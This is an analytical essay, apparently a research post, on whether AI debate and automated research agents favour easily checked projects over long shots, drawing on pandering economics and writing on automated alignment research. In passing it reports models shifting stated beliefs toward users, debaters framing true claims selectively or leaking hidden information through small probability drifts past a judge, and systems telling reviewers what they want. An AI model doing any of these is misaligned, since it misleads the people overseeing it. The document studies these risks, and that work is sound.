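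Some AI models already adjust what they say to their listener. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated belief in a claim follows the user's. In conversation, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1, a score that could be due to chance. When users assigned a task instead of asking a question, the scores rose to 70, 65 and 19. These results didn't come from debates, where an opponent might expose some of this behavior. But they show that a model can learn to follow the listener without debate training, and that the tendency varies widely between models.

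Human advisers can have a similar incentive. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, model an adviser who knows more than the funder about several projects and wants the best one funded, but doesn't care what else the funder could do with the money. If the funder's alternative is moderately attractive, the adviser leans toward projects that look "conditionally better", even when another project would be better for both the adviser and the funder.

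A project looks conditionally better if it is worth more, on average, in the cases where it is the best choice. Suppose the adviser's private estimate is equally likely to be 6 or 15 for the additive, and equally likely to be 10 or 12 for the battery. The battery has the higher average, 11 against 10.5. But the additive is the best choice only when it is worth 15, and the battery is the best choice only when the additive is worth 6, in which case the battery is worth 11 on average. A funder who could earn 12 elsewhere would therefore accept an honest recommendation of the additive and refuse one of the battery. This tempts the adviser to recommend the additive even when it is worth only 6.

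If the two sets of estimates were swapped, the adviser would lean toward the battery. So under Che and colleagues' definition, advisers favor checkable projects only if they can tell good ones from bad better than they can with long shots. That is plausible, since specialists often can't tell which long shot will succeed. In a working-paper version, Dessein, Che and Kartik add that a project becomes more acceptable when its rivals are stronger. Alice's battery would therefore gain credibility if the adviser preferred it to an additive that everyone already thought was excellent.

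### When the judge is right to be skeptical

None of this has to happen if the judge compares expected values and allows for the arguments the debaters left out. Such a judge will accept the battery when it is worth 12.5 and the additive is worth 10.8, and debaters trained with that judge would learn to propose it.

Competition can even favor the bolder option. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) models an election between two candidates who each have some private information. If both propose exactly what their information supports, the voter in this model does best to elect the one with the more extreme information, roughly because each candidate has seen only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. An unusual claim can also be a sign of knowledge. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), true experts report what they know, while uninformed "quacks"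 give more moderate reports because the judge is likely to find those plausible. An extreme report is therefore more likely than a moderate one to come from an expert. But this judge has some independent information about the truth, which Alice's judge may lack.

The best reason for skepticism is that advocates can inflate promises nobody can check. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) gives the example of an academic adviser who wants a company to hire a student. If the adviser calls every student excellent, the company learns nothing and does best not to hire. The adviser does better by recommending every excellent student and slightly fewer than half of the weak ones, because the company should then follow the recommendation.

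Suppose likewise that a third of long shots with a 1 in 32 chance would be worth 400 units if they succeeded and the rest would be worth 200, but every advocate says 400. The average is 267, so the judge should value each project at 8.3 units and choose Bob's. Alice loses even though she told the truth and the judge made no mistake. The judge should act on such a claim only if at least 73% of the advocates who make it are telling the truth, so advocates could inflate about a quarter of these claims and still win.

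If the judge knew that both debaters were honest, this discount would be unjustified and would lead the judge to undervalue the battery. But training can teach debaters honesty only on points where dishonesty tends to lose. An opponent may be unable to refute an inflated payoff that nobody can check for ten years, so the judge can't assume that training has made the debaters honest about the figure of 400.

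Advocates also inflate their figures for projects that aren't long shots. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) quotes a manager who said that many consultants have an incentive to get doubtful projects "through the business case". A second interviewee said planners often know that a budget is too low but find it hard to tell the politicians. These are only interviews, but they concern transport projects, whose real costs everyone eventually learns. A later check may not deter an adviser who needs the project approved now. The judge should therefore ask what Bob, too, stands to gain, and discount each figure by how easily its advocate could have inflated it.

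### Choosing among true answers

An honest debater may still have many true claims to choose from. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can do so honestly while selecting evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which was not part of the question. They argue that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

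In their simplest example, a program has to find any marked entry in a long list, and it can search one half more often than the other. Every entry it returns is correct, however strongly it favors one half. A debater asked to name a project worth more than it costs can favor some projects in the same way. Alice's battery and Bob's additive both qualify, so a debater that always named the additive would never give a wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own plan, since a debate over whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading.

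Holland and colleagues' formal result is narrower. They show that a debater can shift its reported probabilities slightly, in a direction that depends on a hidden fact, and reveal that fact over many rounds with almost no effect on its chance of winning. They measure how much information leaks, not which projects get funded. But small shifts matter for Alice too. Taking two points off each of her five probabilities puts the additive ahead, so if the opponent can't successfully challenge errors that small, a debater can defend either ranking.

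Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a pattern of small errors in the same direction, even when each error is too small to challenge alone. The smallest drift this can detect shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds examined, but examining more rounds means more work for the judge. In their model, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose drift exceeds the limit wins less than 1% of the time.

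A funder could check recommendations in a similar way. If half of all worthwhile projects were long shots and a debater recommended checkable ones 60% of the time, the tilt would be two standard errors from an even split after 100 recommendations, even though each recommendation might be defensible. But the funder would first have to know what share of worthwhile projects are long shots, and learning that would require the same large record of past cases that Alice doesn't have.

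## What would the bias change where AI systems help choose research?

Some AI systems already use simulated debate to decide which research ideas to recommend to scientists. If those debates favor ideas that somebody can check soon, scientists may never see the long shots that ranked low.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that run on Google's Gemini models. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and the agents propose hypotheses and experiments. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) explain that the hypotheses then compete in a tournament. Each hypothesis starts at 1200 on the Elo rating system used in chess. Its rating rises when it beats another hypothesis and falls when it loses. The highest-ranked hypotheses meet in simulated multi-turn debates, while the others get a single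 quick comparison.

The question in the published debate prompt is which hypothesis is better "given that only one can be implemented". The prompt lists five criteria: validity, practical applicability, detail and specificity, novelty, and desirability. Alice's battery should do well on novelty, but Bob should do better on practical applicability and specificity because he can name the additive, the cell and the date of the results. None of the criteria directly covers expected value, though a judge could count it under desirability.

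Testability is also one of Co-Scientist's default requirements, so a scientist should be able to test each hypothesis within the limits they set. The designers chose this deliberately, and it would favor checkable projects even without debate. It makes sense for a laboratory looking for its next experiment. Scientists can also add their own criteria, so someone who wanted long shots could ask for them.

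A small bias in each debate could greatly change which hypotheses reach the top. Suppose checkable hypotheses win 60% of their debates against long shots that are just as good. In the Elo system, that win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. If the tournament has equal numbers of both, and their ratings would otherwise follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, about 78% of the top tenth will be checkable. The effect might be smaller in Co-Scientist because it tends to compare similar hypotheses, so long shots may often debate each other.

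The results also influence which ideas come next. One agent keeps refining the top-ranked hypotheses, and another looks for patterns in the debates and adds its conclusions to the other agents' prompts. If long shots kept losing because they were vague, the agents might describe them better or propose fewer of them. Co-Scientist could therefore adapt to a biased judge much as trained debaters can, but without further training.

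Gottweis and colleagues found that the debate prompt improved the rankings and made them depend less on the order in which the hypotheses appeared. In a blinded test on 11 biomedical problems, experts also rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses higher for novelty and impact than those of other AI systems. This is some evidence that the tournament doesn't select only dull ideas. But a novel idea can also be easy to check, and the experts didn't compare the hypotheses that won the tournament with those that lost.

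The laboratory tests covered ideas that people could check fairly quickly. In one, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat a type of leukemia, and researchers measured the effect on cancer cells after 72 to 96 hours. This resembles Bob's plan to try a known additive in a new cell. In another, it had to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which the researchers had already worked out but not yet published. Quick tests are a sensible way to try out a new system, but these tests can't show how well it ranks ideas that would take ten years to test.

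### AutoResearchClaw's three roles

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also runs the experiments and writes the paper. Three agents discuss what to study. An innovator proposes high-risk hypotheses that challenge conventional assumptions, a pragmatist considers whether they are feasible with the available time and hardware, and a contrarian looks for weaknesses. A fourth agent, the synthesizer, then turns the discussion into two to four falsifiable hypotheses, with criteria for testing each.

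The innovator, whose job is to propose ideas like Alice's, would be her ally. But she would still have to make her case with claims an experiment could prove false, such as "the material conducts." No experiment could disprove "the battery would be worth 400 if it worked," at least until someone builds the battery. The synthesizer might therefore keep her pilot but leave out the battery's potential value, which is the reason to run it.

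Liu and colleagues argue that their system, AutoResearchClaw, should be bolder than earlier ones, because a system that stops at the first failure avoids ambitious experiments by design. When an experiment fails, AutoResearchClaw tries to work out what went wrong, then either adjusts the experiment or moves on to a new hypothesis. The reasoning behind Alice's pilot is similar.

The system also stores lessons from past runs. By default, a lesson loses half its weight every 30 days. If the system kept trying projects like Alice's, nearly all its lessons would come from failures. Those lessons might improve the next attempt or push the system toward safer ideas.

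The main benchmark doesn't show which of these happens. AutoResearchClaw beat an earlier system, AI Scientist v2, by 54.7%, but each topic came with a research question, a dataset and a list of expected results. The benchmark therefore measured how well the system carried out research after people had chosen the question, and it is still only a prediction that the system takes on riskier hypotheses.

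### An adviser trained by debate

Neither system trains its agents to win debates. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute proposes this, though much of the sketch depends on research nobody has done yet. It describes two copies of an AI system. One runs experiments in an isolated data center. The other, called an oracle, can't run code and only advises developers, including on which research directions to pursue first.

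Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgments and also limit the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. They have fairly small tasks in mind, such as choosing a rule for how an AI agent stores information. These tasks would take a person 5 to 15 days, not counting time spent running experiments.

Setting research priorities usually involves a value judgment about how much each result would be worth. A developer who respected the exclusion could ask the oracle how likely each project is to succeed and decide separately what success is worth. This might help long shots, because Alice would no longer have to persuade a debate judge that 400 is the right payoff. The developer would multiply her probability by the value it had chosen.

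But she would still need an answer about her probability, and prover-estimator debate doesn't give one when an argument is unstable. Buhl and colleagues say this makes the protocol safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones.

Getting no answer could hurt a project as much as being rejected. Suppose a developer asks about 40 projects, gets answers on 30, and ranks those 30. If the other ten are mostly long shots, they have been passed over even though nobody argued that they were bad. The developer could avoid this by keeping a list of the unanswered projects and finding another way to assess them.

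Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to misjudge systematically. If experiments showed that judges give too much weight to early results, Alice could block Bob from mentioning that his results will arrive in six months. But this would also keep judges from weighing a legitimate consideration, since early results can have option value.

### Which alignment research can people check?

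Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The work ranges from experiments that take days to theories that nobody yet knows how to test, and researchers disagree about how much each kind matters. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI systems should take over much of this work, because there may be a lot to do and little time. He mainly asks whether people could tell if the results were good, and he distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them.

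| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By a score | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | By experiments and sometimes mathematics | Testing how a model's behavior carries over to new tasks |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing | Working out how an AI system might become dangerous |

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging normal science. Its questions can be vague, such as whether an experiment was interesting, but researchers can test competing interpretations by running more experiments. In conceptual research, people argue and reach a view but never get to see the answer. He thinks the human record there is fairly weak, because disagreements in fields such as philosophy and politics are widespread and persistent.

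AI systems make the problem harder. A reviewer often has good reason to think a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but an AI system may have learned to tell reviewers what they want to hear, or to score well without doing the task. Carlsmith lists debate among the methods that might help but doubts it will always be enough. He suggests that a large team of untrained people might be unable to assess new work in string theory even after hearing AI systems argue about it.

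Conceptual research can become testable later. One of Carlsmith's examples is Irving and colleagues' original 2018 proposal for AI debate. Researchers now run debate experiments using language models far more capable than any that existed then. A funder who insisted in 2018 on evidence that debate works for such models would have had to reject the proposal. However, one success is weak evidence of how often such proposals succeed.

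### Why Carlsmith is optimistic

Carlsmith gives several reasons for optimism. The first AI researchers would only need to match top human experts, so their work would be easier to judge than a far more capable system's. Companies also have strong financial reasons to solve similar evaluation problems in fields such as biology. And he is cautiously optimistic that building these AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

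He emphasizes that experimental research can help conceptual research. AI systems that are good at experiments could run a huge number of them on debate and other ways of checking AI work. They could also study what happens inside AI models and how models behave in unfamiliar situations. People could then use the improved methods to judge conceptual research.

This is a good reason to do checkable work first, provided there is enough time. Suppose a lab can pursue one conceptual idea a month, and 10% of the ideas it picks turn out to be good. Spending six months on better evaluation methods would raise that to 30%. Over 12 months, starting at once gives an average of 1.2 good ideas, and improving the methods first gives 1.8. Over eight months, the averages are 0.8 and 0.6. The two plans break even at nine months. Carlsmith himself lists running out of time as a serious way that automated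 alignment research could fail.

Some critics object that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. Carlsmith's distinction allows for this, because it concerns how people evaluate a finding, not what kind of thinking produced it. For example, two laboratories might get different figures for how quickly the brain clears a chemical, and both figures might hold up in replications. One laboratory may have unknowingly measured something else. Once somebody suggests this explanation, scientists can design an experiment to test it.

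A harder problem is that people can check a flaw that an AI system points out, but not its claim that nothing is missing. If an AI reviewer says that Alice forgot about heat, chemists can look into heat, but they have nothing in particular to check if it says her plan covers everything. Training AI systems on flaws that people can confirm should make them better at finding such flaws, but it doesn't show how many others they overlook.

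Evaluation methods that work on easy questions might also fail on harder ones. Researchers can test debate on questions with known answers and then on slightly harder ones. But if the debaters have learned which arguments people find convincing, they could pass both tests and still mislead people on questions whose answers nobody can check. More experiments on checkable questions would only partly address this problem.

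### Can solving visible problems do harm?

Some people worried about advanced AI argue that working on easily recognized safety problems can do more harm than good. They assume that company leaders and governments will hold back an AI system while they can see a serious problem with it. Solving that problem leads to an earlier release, which leaves less time to work on problems that leaders don't notice or understand. On this view, the most valuable work is making hidden problems visible, which could be almost as good as solving them.

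Extra funding for a visible problem could make a hidden one less likely to be solved before release. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving the hidden problem, and the developer will release its system as soon as somebody solves the visible one. If the visible problem takes five years, there is a 41% chance that the hidden one is solved by then. If extra funding cuts the time to three years, the chance falls to 27%. But if the developer plans to release the system in three years whatever happens, the chance is 27% either way, and the extra funding means that the visible problem is solved before release.

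The argument therefore depends on whether decision-makers wait, and many of its critics doubt that they would. Competition might lead a company to release a system even if everyone could see that it was dangerous. Companies probably differ, and the same company may wait for some problems and not others.

Critics also point out that researchers may need to solve visible problems to make progress on hidden ones. For example, aligning today's models could teach researchers skills they will need for more capable ones. Others are suspicious of any argument that useful work does harm through people's reactions to it. Supporters reply that people already accept this reasoning about research that makes AI more capable, where much of the harm also depends on what others do with the results. Several readers have asked for examples of hidden problems. The request is reasonable, but it puts those who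 advocate working on hidden problems in much the same position as Alice.

If the argument is right, a bias toward checkable projects would do more harm in alignment research than in the battery example, where choosing Bob's project over Alice's loses 1.7 units. Funding the checkable alignment project could also bring the release forward, making the neglected problem more dangerous. But debate could also help, because it gives someone a reason to explain a hidden problem as clearly as possible to a judge who doesn't yet see it.

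### Do strict standards of evidence skew attention?

A related disagreement is about whether research on AI debate itself makes people safer. One side says that ignoring vague or speculative arguments keeps researchers from wasting as much effort on claims that turn out to be wrong, but also skews their work toward problems people already understand, because those are the easiest to describe and demonstrate.

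Suppose an AI system has ten equally serious risks, and researchers can demonstrate four of them. If they fix three of those four, the total risk falls by 30%. But someone who knows only about the four will think it has fallen by 75%, and may see less need for stronger safety measures or international agreements. Better evidence about the four risks wouldn't correct this mistake, because the other six would still be missing from the estimate.

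The other side replies that AI safety doesn't ignore speculative arguments, since the field grew out of them. They add that safety workers in other fields, such as those who put seat belts in cars, mostly didn't worry about this kind of overconfidence and still made people safer, so an argument that condemned most of their work would go too far. They accept that false confidence could make some safety research harmful, but expect the effect to be too small to change which research is worth doing.

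Their opponents say that cars are a poor comparison because car makers could learn from accidents and correct their estimates of the risk. Developers can build an AI system without understanding it well, they argue, and a single failure might be impossible to reverse. Supporters of the comparison reply that analogies with other fields are often poor guides, but that reasoning from first principles is often worse.

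Neither side measured how much attention each kind of problem gets. A field that grew out of speculative arguments could still spend most of its money on projects with quick results, so its origins don't show which kind gets more. The seat belt example shows that safety work can succeed without anyone allowing for false confidence, but not how large the effect would be for AI. A survey of which projects alignment funders support and turn down would provide better evidence than either comparison.

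### What automated researchers can do with a score

Research with measurable targets has advanced quickly. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and refined their methods.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this kind of test to ten problems, including deception, flattery and attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules. Automated researchers proposed training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks without making the model much less capable. For all ten problems, the best methods significantly reduced the problem. They also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers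 hadn't optimized for, in simulated conversations designed to expose bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If the model had started at 60 out of 100, the automated researchers would have raised it to 94 and the human researchers to 68. The automated researchers got their result by testing repeatedly, so the difference may reflect how many versions they could try as well as how good their ideas were.

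Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues conclude that current systems may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but they limit this conclusion to well-characterized failures, which people had already identified and learned to measure. They didn't ask the automated researchers to decide which failures matter most or to find one that no benchmark covers.

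The study supports Carlsmith's expectation that AI systems will be good at alignment research that people can measure. It doesn't yet support his further hope that this work will help people judge conceptual research, because improving a deception score is different from improving people's ability to judge a new theory of deception.

Results like these could justify spending more on checkable work even if the judge is unbiased. If automation cut the cost of Bob's trial from 8 units to 1, its net value would rise from 2.8 to 9.8, above Alice's 4.5. But a funder with 9 units could then pay for both. Cheap automated research could therefore leave more money and human time for long shots, unless funders decide that only research they can automate is worth paying for.

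### Has debate made any system neglect long shots?

The harm to long shots is a prediction based on how these systems choose ideas and on what researchers know about LLM judges. None of these studies shows that it has happened. Gottweis and colleagues tested whether debate improved Co-Scientist's rankings, but didn't report whether it lowered the rankings of long shots. Liu and colleagues tested research on questions that people had chosen, and Buhl and colleagues described a system that doesn't exist yet.

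Even if a system did propose few long shots, debate might not be the reason. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites critics who say that such systems choose problems in a biased way and that training models on people's preferences makes the models' ideas less varied. Both problems could occur in a system that doesn't use debate.

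Outsiders would often find the bias hard to investigate. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% came with any account of how the developers had checked that ideas were new. These percentages are rough, particularly the last, because the people classifying the systems agreed less often about novelty than about which files were public.

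To test for the effect, developers could write pairs of hypotheses with the same stated expected value, one checkable and one a long shot, and have the same model compare each pair with and without a debate. If long shots won 50% of the comparisons without debate and 40% with it, developers would need about 200 comparisons with debate and 200 without for the difference to reach two standard errors. To find out whether the effect also occurs in real use, they would have to record the hypotheses their systems rejected.
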